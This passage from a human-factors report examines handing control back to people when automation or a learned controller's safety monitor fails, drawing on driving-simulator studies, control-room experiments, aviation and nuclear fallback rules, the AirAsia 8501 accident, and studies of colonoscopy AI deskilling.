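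Automatic braking may be a more useful form of help. *Adaptable Take-Over Concepts* (2022) tested four designs in a simulator. The basic design had one takeover request. The second allowed a partial takeover, in which drivers steered while the car kept controlling its speed. The third added extra warnings and automatic braking, and the fourth combined these with the partial takeover. The combined design had significantly fewer collisions than the basic one. It also gave drivers a longer minimum time to collision and gentler swerves than either the basic design or partial takeover alone, so the warnings and braking probably account for much of the benefit. A system that brakes when the driver doesn't act is closer to a minimal risk manoeuvre than to a gradual transfer of steering.

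| Experiment | Gradual version | Better than the abrupt version | No better, or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Dintel, 30 drivers avoiding a stationary car | Wheel keeps guiding the driver | Steadier steering, gentler swerves | Less room when passing; too few crashes to compare |
| Kondo, Wada and Sonoda, automated to manual driving | Guidance fades after the driver steers | Steadier than switching off at the request | No clear gain over switching off at the response |
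| Maggi and colleagues, 16 drivers changing lanes | Lane or blind-spot assistance for part of the handover | Drivers accepted strong guidance if the car had started | Drivers resisted it if they had started; some seemed confused |
| Zhou and colleagues, 32 drivers behind a braking car | Driver and automation each have half the control | Longer minimum time to collision | Several crashes in urgent events |
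| *Adaptable Take-Over Concepts*, simulated takeovers | Partial takeover with warnings and automatic braking | Fewer collisions, gentler swerves | Gain may come mainly from the warnings and braking |

More recent work adjusts the handover to the driver. In *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025), the car shifts authority according to how well the driver is steering. In computer simulations of a standard lane change, it followed the path better and more stably than with conventional handovers. These tests had no human drivers, so they can't show whether people would understand a handover whose speed keeps changing. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) recorded how people drove in the first seconds after resuming control, to build a more realistic computer model of human drivers.

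*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares manual driving with automation in which the driver and car steer together and automation in which they take turns. After each automated drive, participants reported whether they had enough control and felt responsible. Their answers could reveal confusion that steering data don't show, but Maggi's participants apparently misjudged how much control they had, so researchers should also check what drivers do.

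### Sharing or trading control

These experiments draw on an older dispute about whether people and automation should share control or trade it. In traded control, one steers while the other waits or supervises, so switching between them requires a handover.

Supporters of shared control argue that a driver who always has a hand on the wheel can feel what the automation is doing and where it is performing poorly. They say this keeps the driver involved, so a failure requires a smaller change in what the driver is doing. In a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), a sensor failed just before a bend without alerting the driver. The drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had been relying on full automation left the road.

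Supporters of trading reply that a silent failure just before a bend is rare, and that sharing allows human errors that automation could prevent. They also have evidence from a simulator experiment in which Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020) had drivers avoid a pedestrian with different types of automatic steering. If the automation steers correctly in 99 of 100 emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other, their results imply about 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies when it has full control, 55 when it shares control and guides the driver strongly, and 228 when it shares control and guides weakly. But when the automation steered the wrong way or did nothing, full automation led to more collisions than sharing.

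Sharing can also make people drive faster. Melman and colleagues (2017) found that drivers averaged 113 km/h with steering guidance and 106 km/h without it. Sharing also doesn't necessarily prevent problems when the guidance is lost. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, cites a driving study in which an aid that guided drivers continuously harmed their lane keeping more than aids that sometimes left them to steer alone.

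Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) compared traded and shared control on a test track, using the same automation, which guided the car too close to a parked one. The automation switched off when drivers intervened under traded control, whereas shared control let them correct it without switching it off, although they felt the wheel pushing back. Drivers preferred shared control in this situation. One proposed compromise, still largely a hypothesis, is to share control where the automation's limits are hard to predict, and to trade it on simple roads where the car can warn early and reach a safe state by itself.

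The two sides are partly considering different decisions. A manufacturer choosing a system has to weigh rare failures against all the crashes that automation prevents, so the failure rate matters. For a driver whose system has just failed, only the chance of recovering matters. Someone can therefore consistently prefer full automation overall and still want a gradual handover when it fails, unless the automation is giving wrong commands.

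### How much automation to keep

Control rooms face a similar choice about how much work to automate. O'Hara and Higgins describe a trade-off in which more automation improves normal performance but makes failures harder to handle. In the meta-analysis that supports this pattern, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found that the main losses appeared when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

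In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) tested the trade-off at Idaho National Laboratory. Sixteen employees, four with process control experience, ran a simulated chemical plant with seven levels, temperatures and concentrations to keep within range. Before the experiment, they had to control the plant by hand for ten minutes without triggering a safety shutdown.

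They then used four levels of automation. At the manual level, they did everything themselves. At the intermediate level, the computer suggested corrections and carried out the ones they approved. At the adaptable level, they chose which parts of the plant to automate. At the automatic level, the computer ran the plant while they supervised. During each session, customers changed their orders and pumps developed faults that the automation could not correct.

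| Level of automation | Time out of range in the minute after a changed order | Time out of range in the minute after a fault | Shutdowns per 100 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 s | 5.8 s | 6 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 s | 7.0 s | 6 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 s | 11.9 s | 11 |
| Automatic | 1.0 s | 16.7 s | 13 |

After a changed order, full automation saved 7 seconds compared with manual control, but after a fault it lost almost 11. If all seconds count equally, full automation does better unless faults make up nearly two in five of these events. Real faults are much rarer than that, but a plant owner may care more about a few dangerous minutes than about many slightly imprecise ones.

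The shutdown figures are less reliable because one participant had 23 shutdowns after faults, almost half of the total. Participants were also still improving on the fourth day. After a fault, they averaged 15.1 seconds out of range on the first day and 8.1 on the last, so some of the difficulty came from inexperience.

Le Blanc and colleagues found that people using intermediate automation handled faults almost as well as those working by hand, which suggests that it would be a good step on the way to manual control. However, they compared fixed levels of automation and did not test what happens while a plant moves from one to another. Someone who has supervised full automation for an hour may perform worse at the intermediate level than someone who has worked at that level all along.

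A medium level of automation doesn't always do best in other experiments. In one by Lorenz and colleagues (2001), described by O'Hara and Higgins, students managed faults with an automated system that sometimes failed. They coped worse with its failures if it normally diagnosed the fault and recommended actions than if it only guided their search. Performance was also worse when the system carried out the actions itself. This fits Onnasch's boundary, because even at the medium level the system recommended what to do.

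It is also uncertain whether the trade-off occurs in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for it in realistic nuclear control-room simulations with trained operators and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test what happens when automation fails. Most of the experiments that O'Hara and Higgins reviewed used simplified simulations, often with inexperienced participants, and they note that professionals make decisions differently. Nuclear operators have procedures, colleagues and years of practice that students lack. The trade-off is well supported in the laboratory, but its size in a real control room is unknown.

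Briefly returning a task to a person may also help. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), people were about 66 per cent better at detecting automation failures after a period of monitoring the engine by hand. O'Hara and Higgins found no other direct test of whether changing the level of automation helps people deal with its failure.

### How much confusion is too much

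No experiment has measured both the time that a gradual handover gains and the failures that its extra modes cause. A calculation can show how many such failures would cancel the benefit. Let $p_a$ be the share of people who respond too late in an abrupt handover, and $p_g$ the share who do so in a gradual one. Suppose that mode confusion causes failure in a share $q$ of the gradual handovers in which the person responds in time. The gradual handover then fails less often as long as

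$$q < \frac{p_a - p_g}{1 - p_g}.$$

In the earlier example, 17.5 per cent of drivers were late with a 7-second budget and 0.4 per cent with a 20-second one. If a gradual handover extends the budget to 20 seconds, it is the better response unless mode confusion causes failure in more than about 17 per cent of cases.

That is a generous allowance, but it depends heavily on how quickly people respond and how much time each design gives them.

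| Assumption | Late, abrupt | Late, gradual | Confusion failures that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 4 s, log standard deviation 0.6 | 17.5% | 0.4% | 17% |
| The same, but log standard deviation 0.4 | 8.1% | 0.003% | 8% |
| Median 5 s, log standard deviation 0.33, roughly as in Maggi and colleagues | 15% | Almost none | 15% |
| Median 2 s, log standard deviation 0.6 | 1.8% | Almost none | 2% |
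| First row, but the abrupt design allows 10 s | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6% |
| First row, but drivers slow to a median of 10 s when they have 20 s | 17.5% | 12.4% | 6% |

The third row uses takeover times from drivers who had no deadline and might have been faster in an emergency. The times in the fourth row are closer to those of van Dintel's drivers, who knew that another obstacle was coming. For people that fast, even a little confusion cancels the benefit of a gradual handover. It is most valuable for people who are slow to respond, such as those who are reading or have not seen a failure for months. The last row assumes that people use up nearly half of any extra time, as some comparisons of short time budgets suggest, but this is probably too pessimistic for a budget as long as 20 seconds.

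Confusion doesn't always lead to failure. If half of all drivers misunderstood a gradual handover, as may have happened in one of Maggi's conditions, failures would exceed the 17 per cent limit only if more than a third of those drivers failed as a result. In that experiment, the apparent effect was that drivers kept to their lane less steadily, which is unlikely to cause a crash on an empty motorway but could matter on a narrow road.

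The calculation so far has ignored the mistakes people can make after an abrupt handover. If 5 per cent of those who respond in time do the wrong thing, the abrupt design fails in about 22 per cent of cases, and the limit for the gradual design rises to 21 per cent. This limit covers all wrong actions in the gradual handover, including those not caused by confusion.

The comparison also has to cover failures of the remaining automation, since the gradual design allows 20 seconds only if something keeps the process safe for that long. A verified fallback controller may be able to do this, but a learned controller that has lost its safety filter may not, as the docking simulations showed. If such a controller keeps doing part of the work during the handover, its failures could easily outweigh the benefit of the extra time.

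## What operators should do first

Whether control passes to the operator all at once or in steps, the operator usually has to act before knowing what has failed. Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical plants and railways all have rules for this situation. These differ in detail but mostly lead to the same order: the operator steadies the process, finds out what still works, chooses how to carry on, and only then looks for the fault.

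### The order of action

Operators should steady the process first because this gives them more time for everything else. Suppose the water in the tank is at 8 metres when the controller disengages and the valve jumps fully open. Customers are drawing water as fast as a half-open valve would supply it, so the level rises 1 centimetre a second. An operator who looks for the fault first has 195 seconds before the valve must start to close.

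Another operator knows that the valve usually stands at about 60 per cent and sets it there after 30 seconds. That setting is wrong, and the level rises 35 centimetres before the valve reaches it. But the level then rises by only 0.2 centimetres a second, so it takes almost 14 minutes to rise the remaining 165 centimetres. By the nuclear estimates quoted earlier, about 70 crews in 100 would still have no diagnosis after 195 seconds, but only about 3 in 100 after the longer time.

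Sometimes the known safe setting is the current one. OPSGROUP's article for pilots, *I feel the need for reliable speed*, advises them to decide whether the aircraft is already safe and to act immediately only if it isn't. An airliner in level cruise with sensible pitch and thrust is usually safe, as Air France 447 was when its autopilot disconnected.

Next, the operator has to find out which functions and indications remain, since the response depends on them. A mode display helps if there is one. Moving a control slightly shows whether the process still responds. Agreement between similar instruments is weak evidence that they are correct. SmartCockpit's *A340 Unreliable Speed Indication*, a copy of Airbus training slides, warns that all the airspeed readings may agree and still be wrong. Pitch and thrust give a separate check on airspeed.

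The operator can then continue with reduced automation, take manual control or stop. The operator can make this choice before diagnosing the failure because it depends mainly on what works now, and much less on why the rest failed. Diagnosis comes last because it takes longest and people who diagnose in a hurry are often wrong.

The order has exceptions. A fire or gas leak may leave no time to check the instruments, and in some processes the safe setting depends on the fault.

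### Rules that sectors already use

Airline pilots memorise fixed pitch and thrust settings for when they can't trust the airspeed reading. On the A340, according to SmartCockpit, these are full take-off thrust with the nose 15 degrees up just after take-off, then climb thrust with the nose 10 degrees up, reduced to 5 degrees above 10,000 feet. Pitch and thrust largely determine an aircraft's speed, so these settings keep it safe whatever the gauges show. Pilots also switch off the automation that relies on airspeed. If the reading is falsely high, automatic thrust may reduce power until the aircraft stalls, as *Unreliable Airspeed Indications* explains.

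These settings are meant to keep an aircraft safe for a short time, mainly near the ground. A pilot who applied 5 degrees of pitch and climb thrust in level cruise could start an unnecessary climb. Barthe therefore describes a second stage, in which the crew levels off once the aircraft is stable at a safe altitude, using a table that gives pitch and thrust for its weight, altitude and flap setting. The crew then looks for the faulty source.

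During an automatic landing in fog, the crew's response to a failure depends on height. Aircraft with a duplicated landing system have an alert height, typically 100 or 200 feet above the runway. If part of the system fails above that height, the crew abandons the approach. If it fails below, they let the landing continue, because the remaining part can finish it. They go around if a warning shows that the whole system can no longer land the aircraft, unless they can see well enough to land by hand. An airliner approaching normally at 140 knots descends about 12 feet a second, so from 100 feet the crew has roughly 8 seconds before touchdown.

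Under nuclear rules in Germany and Britain, designers generally don't rely on operators to act in the first 30 minutes after a serious fault, so automatic systems must keep the reactor safe for that long. The rule doesn't forbid operators to act sooner, but they shouldn't need to. American practice has allowed shorter times for some events.

Early action can do harm. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The water level in one vessel was rising, so the operators concluded that the reactor had too much water. Within about five minutes they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically, and about half the core later melted.

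Plants at that time mostly had a separate procedure for each kind of accident, so a crew had to identify the accident before choosing one. American plants later adopted symptom-based procedures. The crew now checks a fixed list of safety functions, such as stopping the chain reaction and cooling the core, and restores the most important one that is failing, whatever the cause.

Under the international standard IEC 61511, a process plant may keep running with an automatic safety function bypassed only if a hazard analysis shows that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. One such measure might be assigning someone solely to watch a separate gauge. If the measures can't keep the plant safe, the operator has to bring it to a safe state.

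The length of the bypass matters too. Suppose a plant needs a shutdown function once every ten years on average, and the function fails one time in a hundred. Bypassing it with no other measures makes the risk a hundred times higher, so eight hours carry as much risk as 33 normal days. A manager might accept that for an urgent repair. But the calculation assumes that the plant rarely needs the function. Some of the simulated docking controllers described earlier needed their safety filter in more than one step in four, so even a very short bypass would be too risky for a controller like that.

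Railways compensate for lost safeguards by limiting speed. Under American federal rules, a train whose automatic protection fails on the way may continue to a place where the crew can report the failure. It may travel at up to 40 miles an hour if the line has working block signals. Otherwise it may go no faster than 20 miles an hour, and the driver must be able to stop within half the distance he or she can see, so that eyesight can replace some of the lost protection.

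### Why deciding in advance saves time

If operators have a rule prepared in advance, most of the decision is already made when they need to respond. Suppose they have 8 seconds to act, and their response times follow the lognormal curve used earlier, with a log standard deviation of 0.6. If they only have to notice a signal and carry out a known action, with a median time of 4 seconds, about 12 per cent respond too late. If they also have to choose the action, and this raises the median to 7 seconds, 41 per cent respond too late.

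A fallback rule written in advance gives its writers weeks to debate the cases and lets a second operator know what the first is about to do. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fallback should be "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response". It proposes giving each warning signal a threshold, a fixed action and a named person responsible for the next step. A breach first narrows what the system may do. If breaches persist, the system returns to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person has to authorise further action. The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how much this helps. The thresholds need tuning, because sensitive ones create false alarms and more work for reviewers.

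Operators can follow a prepared rule only if they notice the condition that triggers it. On the Malaysia Airlines A330 with the covered airspeed probes, red flags replaced the speed readings early in the take-off run. The crew did not see or respond to them until the aircraft was going too fast to stop safely, according to ATSB's *Alerts and guidance for unreliable airspeed indications on take-off*. Airbus' *Unreliable airspeed at takeoff* stresses that pilots must watch the speed throughout the run so that they can still reject the take-off.

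A rule can also be wrong for the situation, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Rules based on the state of the process are less prone to this problem than rules based on a list of faults, because an unforeseen fault may still produce a familiar state.

### AirAsia 8501

On 28 December 2014, AirAsia flight 8501, an A320, was cruising at 32,000 feet from Surabaya to Singapore with 162 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, identifies the first in a chain of causes as cracked solder in a unit that limits how far the rudder can move. When the unit failed, the limit froze at its last value. The autopilot and automatic thrust still worked, and KNKT judged that the failure did not threaten the flight.

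The fault triggered a caution at 23:01 universal time, and the caution returned after about 8 minutes, then 4, then 2. The first three times, the crew followed the instruction on the display and used overhead buttons to switch two flight augmentation computers off and on, one at a time. These computers control the rudder limit, among other functions. The reset cleared the fault each time.

Less than a minute after the fourth caution, one of the computers lost power. The recorder showed the same pattern as three days earlier, when the same captain had watched an engineer pull the computers' circuit breakers on the ground. KNKT concluded that the crew had probably pulled the breakers in flight. A pilot has to leave the seat to reach the second computer's breakers.

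The two computers back each other up, so the autopilot stayed on when the first lost power. Power returned about ten seconds later, but the computer's functions could not be restored until a pilot also switched the overhead button off and on, and nobody did. When the second computer lost power a few seconds later, neither was working. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, the flight controls changed to alternate law, and the rudder moved 2 degrees to the left.

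The aircraft rolled left at 6 degrees a second. Neither pilot moved the stick for nine seconds, and by then the bank was 54 degrees. The first officer, who was flying, then pulled back hard. The aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet a minute, stalled and fell into the sea, killing everyone on board.

After the reset, the crew could still have flown the aircraft in alternate law, so the reset alone did not make the crash inevitable. But it turned a harmless fault into an abrupt handover of control to the crew, and the nine-second delay suggests that the first officer did not expect one. The captain's experience with the reset three days earlier was on a parked aircraft, where it has no such effect, so it was a poor guide to what would happen in flight.

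The manual restricted resets in flight to a list of computers, but also said that before acting on others the crew must "fully understand the consequences". KNKT found this open to several interpretations, since a captain who had watched the reset work might think he understood its consequences. The crew also had no approved way to silence a repeated caution. On a flight nine days earlier, the same fault had occurred 13 times, and the pilots had used the standard reset. The crew of flight 8501 could have kept using the standard reset or left the limit frozen.

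Operators should therefore not reset a protective computer during operation unless a procedure allows it in that phase. Before resetting one of a pair, they should confirm that the other is performing its function, not just receiving power. Someone should also be ready, before the reset begins, to take manual control.

### A decision table

The choice between reduced automation, manual control and stopping depends mainly on whether the system can stop safely, how much time operators have to act, and whether anyone can independently check the remaining automation.

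The margin can differ greatly depending on whether the suspect controller is on or off. While it is on, it may give a dangerous command at any moment. Once it is off, the process may stay safe for a while without anyone touching it. The margin with the controller on shows whether the operator can leave it running while investigating. If it can't be left running, the margin with it off shows whether a person can take over.

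A time margin is short if slow operators would not respond within it, even if average ones would. If the median response time is 4 seconds, the figure used for drivers, one person in a hundred takes more than 16 seconds. If the median is 4.6 minutes, the figure for nuclear crews, one crew in a hundred takes almost 19 minutes.

An independent check needs an instrument or limit that doesn't depend on the failed part and reacts before the process leaves its safe region. The remaining automation means the fallback controller and ordinary control loops. It includes the learned controller only if engineers have tested it without its monitor.

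| Safe stopped state? | Margin with the suspect controller off | Can anyone check the remaining automation? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Long | Yes | Continue with reduced automation for a limited time, then stop |
| Yes | Long | No | Take manual control and stop |
| Yes | Short | Yes | Let the remaining automation stop the system |
| Yes | Short | No | Trigger a separate automatic shutdown |
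| No | Long | Yes | Continue with reduced automation to a place where stopping is safe |
| No | Long | No | Take manual control and go to such a place |
| No | Short | Yes | Stay with the remaining automation until conditions are steadier |
| No | Short | No | Apply the fixed safe setting by hand; designers must prevent this case |

The autoland rule below the alert height matches the row with no safe stop, a short margin and automation that the crew can check. In the last row, operators have no good response, and Bainbridge thought nobody should build systems that can get into that situation.

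Consider a car that a learned controller is driving at 110 km/h when its monitor fails. It has 0.85 metres between its side and the edge of the lane. If a steering error pushes it sideways with an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it leaves the lane in

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.85}{2}} \approx 0.9 \text{ seconds}.$$

No driver can reliably catch that, so the car must switch off the learned controller without waiting for a person. Even if the steering only held its last position, the car would soon drift out of a curved lane. The margin is short in both cases, but the car can stop. If it has a fallback controller with its own sensors and a separate check, the response in the table is an automatic stop, preferably on the hard shoulder. At a gentle 2 metres per second squared, stopping takes 15 seconds and 233 metres. A driver who is ready can take over in that time, but the stop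 must not depend on the driver doing so.

Airliners don't fly on learned controllers today, but the table would work for one that did while it was in cruise. Pilots have little time to act while the controller is on, because an aircraft rolling as fast as flight 8501 passes 45 degrees of bank in less than 8 seconds. They usually have much longer once it is off if the aircraft is trimmed, although they may have to stop a roll. An aircraft can't stop safely in the air, so the pilots should disconnect the learned controller, hold pitch and thrust, and compare their main and standby instruments. If the instruments agree, they can engage a conventional autopilot and fly to a suitable airport. If they have no autopilot they can check, they should fly there by hand and tell air traffic control, because the close vertical spacing at cruising altitudes requires automatic altitude control.

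For the chemical reactor, a learned controller feeds one chemical into another and sets the cooling. The reaction releases heat. The obvious stop is to close the feed, but chemical that has already gone in and not yet reacted can still heat the reactor. If the cooling then fails, the temperature can reach

$$T_{\max} = T + x\,\Delta T,$$

where $T$ is the present temperature, $\Delta T$ is the rise if the whole batch reacted without cooling, and $x$ is the share of the batch still waiting to react. Suppose $T$ is 80 °C, $\Delta T$ is 150 °C and a dangerous second reaction starts at 120 °C. With 20 per cent unreacted the reactor can reach 110 °C, so closing the feed leads to a safe state. With 40 per cent it could reach 140 °C, and the reactor is safe only as long as the cooling works.

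In both cases the operator should switch off the learned controller, close the feed and let a conventional loop hold the usual temperature. Maximum cooling can be dangerous because it slows the reaction and leaves chemical unreacted. The operator can check the loop with a separate thermometer and estimate the unreacted share from the heat that the cooling water has removed. If 20 per cent is unreacted, the process can stay in this state during repairs. If 40 per cent is unreacted, the row for no safe stopped state applies until enough has reacted. If cooling fails before then, there may be too little time for a person to respond, so an automatic system should add a chemical that stops the reaction or empty the reactor into a cold tank.

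### Who decides and who does what

When there are two operators, one should control the process and the other should deal with the failure. On an Airbus, the pilot flying controls the flight path, navigates and handles the radio. The other pilot reads the displayed procedure and carries it out when asked. According to the manuals that KNKT reproduces, the procedure starts only when the aircraft is on a safe path, and both pilots must check any computer reset. The captain can take control at any time, but has to say so.

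On flight 8501 this division broke down. The captain called out "pull down", which could mean nose up or nose down, and the first officer pulled back harder. Later both pilots moved their sticks at once. The computers added the two signals, so the captain's slight push did little against the first officer's nearly full pull. The captain never announced that he was taking control. He twice held the button that disables the other stick, but for only 2 and 5 seconds. Holding it for 40 seconds would have kept the other stick disabled after he let go. The stall warning also drowned out the spoken alert that both pilots were using their sticks.

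*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that each transfer of authority leave a record of who had control, when it changed and whether the recipient accepted it. In a cockpit, the voice recorder provides this record by capturing the spoken call and reply. A plant needs a log and a named person with authority over the learned controller on each shift.

A lone operator can't divide the work, so the automation must either stop the process or hold it steady while the operator reads. Where a safe stopped state exists, one person should be free to stop the process without asking permission, since an unnecessary stop usually costs only money. Two people should have to agree before anyone bypasses a safeguard or restarts the process, because a mistaken restart can kill people.

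### When to re-engage

Operators should wait to restore the automation until they know the cause or have isolated the faulty part, even though restoring it sooner would reduce their workload. The AirAsia aircraft had 23 recorded problems with its rudder limiter in 2014. Engineers mostly reset the computers and ran a test, which the system passed. A cracked joint can make contact during a test and open again in flight. After engineers replaced one computer on 25 December, the aircraft flew to Kuala Lumpur and back without trouble, but the fault returned two days later.

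A quiet period is therefore weak evidence of a repair, though a long one is better than a short one. If an unrepaired fault recurs at random every 8 minutes on average, the chance that it does not recur for 24 minutes is $e^{-3}$, or about 5 per cent. If it recurs once a day on average, the operator would have to wait three days for the same confidence.

The operator should also confirm that the function works properly, because an autopilot, for example, can re-engage while its airspeed readings are false. Before the operator switches back to automatic control, the process should be steady and well inside its limits, and the controller's output should match the manual setting so that the output doesn't jump. Someone should then stay at the controls, ready to disconnect the controller.

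Automatic recovery attempts should also be limited, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends. A reasonable rule is to leave the function off if it fails again after one or two resets, or if the failures come closer together, as they did on flight 8501. If the process can't safely do without the function, operators should return to the decision table instead.

Operators should keep a learned controller off until its monitor has rejected a dangerous test command, and then restart it with tighter limits.

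## Training for the loss of safeguards

Operators can follow this order of action only if they can still perform each step, often after months of automated control. Some of the skills they need last well without practice, but others fade within months.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments until they were proficient, then kept them from flying for four months. Afterwards, the trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising that something was wrong. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) points out that American licensing rules reflect the same difference. A pilot can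 go almost two years without flying and still fly without passengers in good weather, but may not fly by instruments after six months of inactivity.

Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the work. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off while following the flight director's steering bars. Only two ever practised without the bars as well, and none practised navigating without the flight management computer.

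The pilots' hand flying had held up fairly well. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases on autopilot, 11 of 48 by hand with the steering bars, and 7 of 48 by hand without them. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble with abandoned landings, which are busier, and missed the assigned speed in 14 of 64 cases.

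The pilots did much worse at navigation. Without the computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but only one completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the approach by two nautical miles or more, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. The pilots knew how to work the equipment, but they didn't keep checking the chart to see where they were and what came next.

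The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly switching off the system that would have announced them. The table gives the number of pilots out of 16.

| Hidden fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned height or heading, or set off the stall warning | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
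| One heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

When the airspeed reading was false, nearly all of the pilots diagnosed the fault, but most had trouble keeping the aircraft safe in the meantime. Nearly all of the pilots set off the stall warning. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had no more than two warnings, and the rest had between four and 13.

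The experiment can't prove that automation caused these weaknesses, because it had no comparison group and nobody had tested the pilots earlier in their careers. The second pilot in the simulator also had orders not to point out mistakes, so normal two-pilot crews would probably have made fewer. But the pattern matches the 1971 result, where the cause was clear. It also fits Petitt's argument in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft* (2018) that poor understanding may matter more in recent accidents than lost flying skill.

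Casner and colleagues think pilots might keep their mental skills by following closely what the automation does. They asked 16 pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 7 per cent when they flew fully by hand. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with so few pilots that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and it doesn't show which caused which. Casner and colleagues also doubt that people can learn to watch a reliable system much more closely, so practice is the safer remedy.

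### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence about a learned system comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Image-recognition software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

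*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction because the doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

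The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one additional patient in every 17. The rate fell in all four clinics, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The groups may have differed, though. The study was observational and had no comparison clinics that went without AI over the same months. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The doctors may therefore have seen different patients or been more rushed, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking.

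Another result is hard to explain by lost skill alone. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before. Either there were fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors' searching had become so much worse that the software couldn't make up for it. Having fewer adenomas to find would also explain part of the drop without AI. The number of advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) per examination hardly changed.

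Detection rates can also drift for other reasons. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration, rates rose by 4 points at sites with AI and fell slightly at sites without it, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. In a reply to letters about their work, Budzyń and colleagues call it "hypothesis-generating".

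Later studies have not found the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
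|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one remains possible. The inexperienced doctors had up to two years to learn from ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, likewise found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI over three years. But they studied a single hospital, and their team included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) points out.

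In the Norwegian study, Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish study more closely matches the situation of an operator whose safeguard has just failed, because that operator will have been relying on the automation until then. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The risk is plausible enough to justify checking performance without AI, but its size is uncertain.

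### Rehearsed failures and unexpected ones

Airline pilots already practise failures in simulators, often knowing which one is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether that practice helps when the failure is unexpected. They gave 18 airline pilots three events that regular training covers: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. When the events were presented as they are in training, the pilots responded correctly and in similar ways. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Although the pilots had practised the responses, they had rarely practised recognising when to use them.

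The 2014 experiment gives a similar hint. Seven of the 16 pilots said their regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three hidden faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines practise only a few familiar failures.

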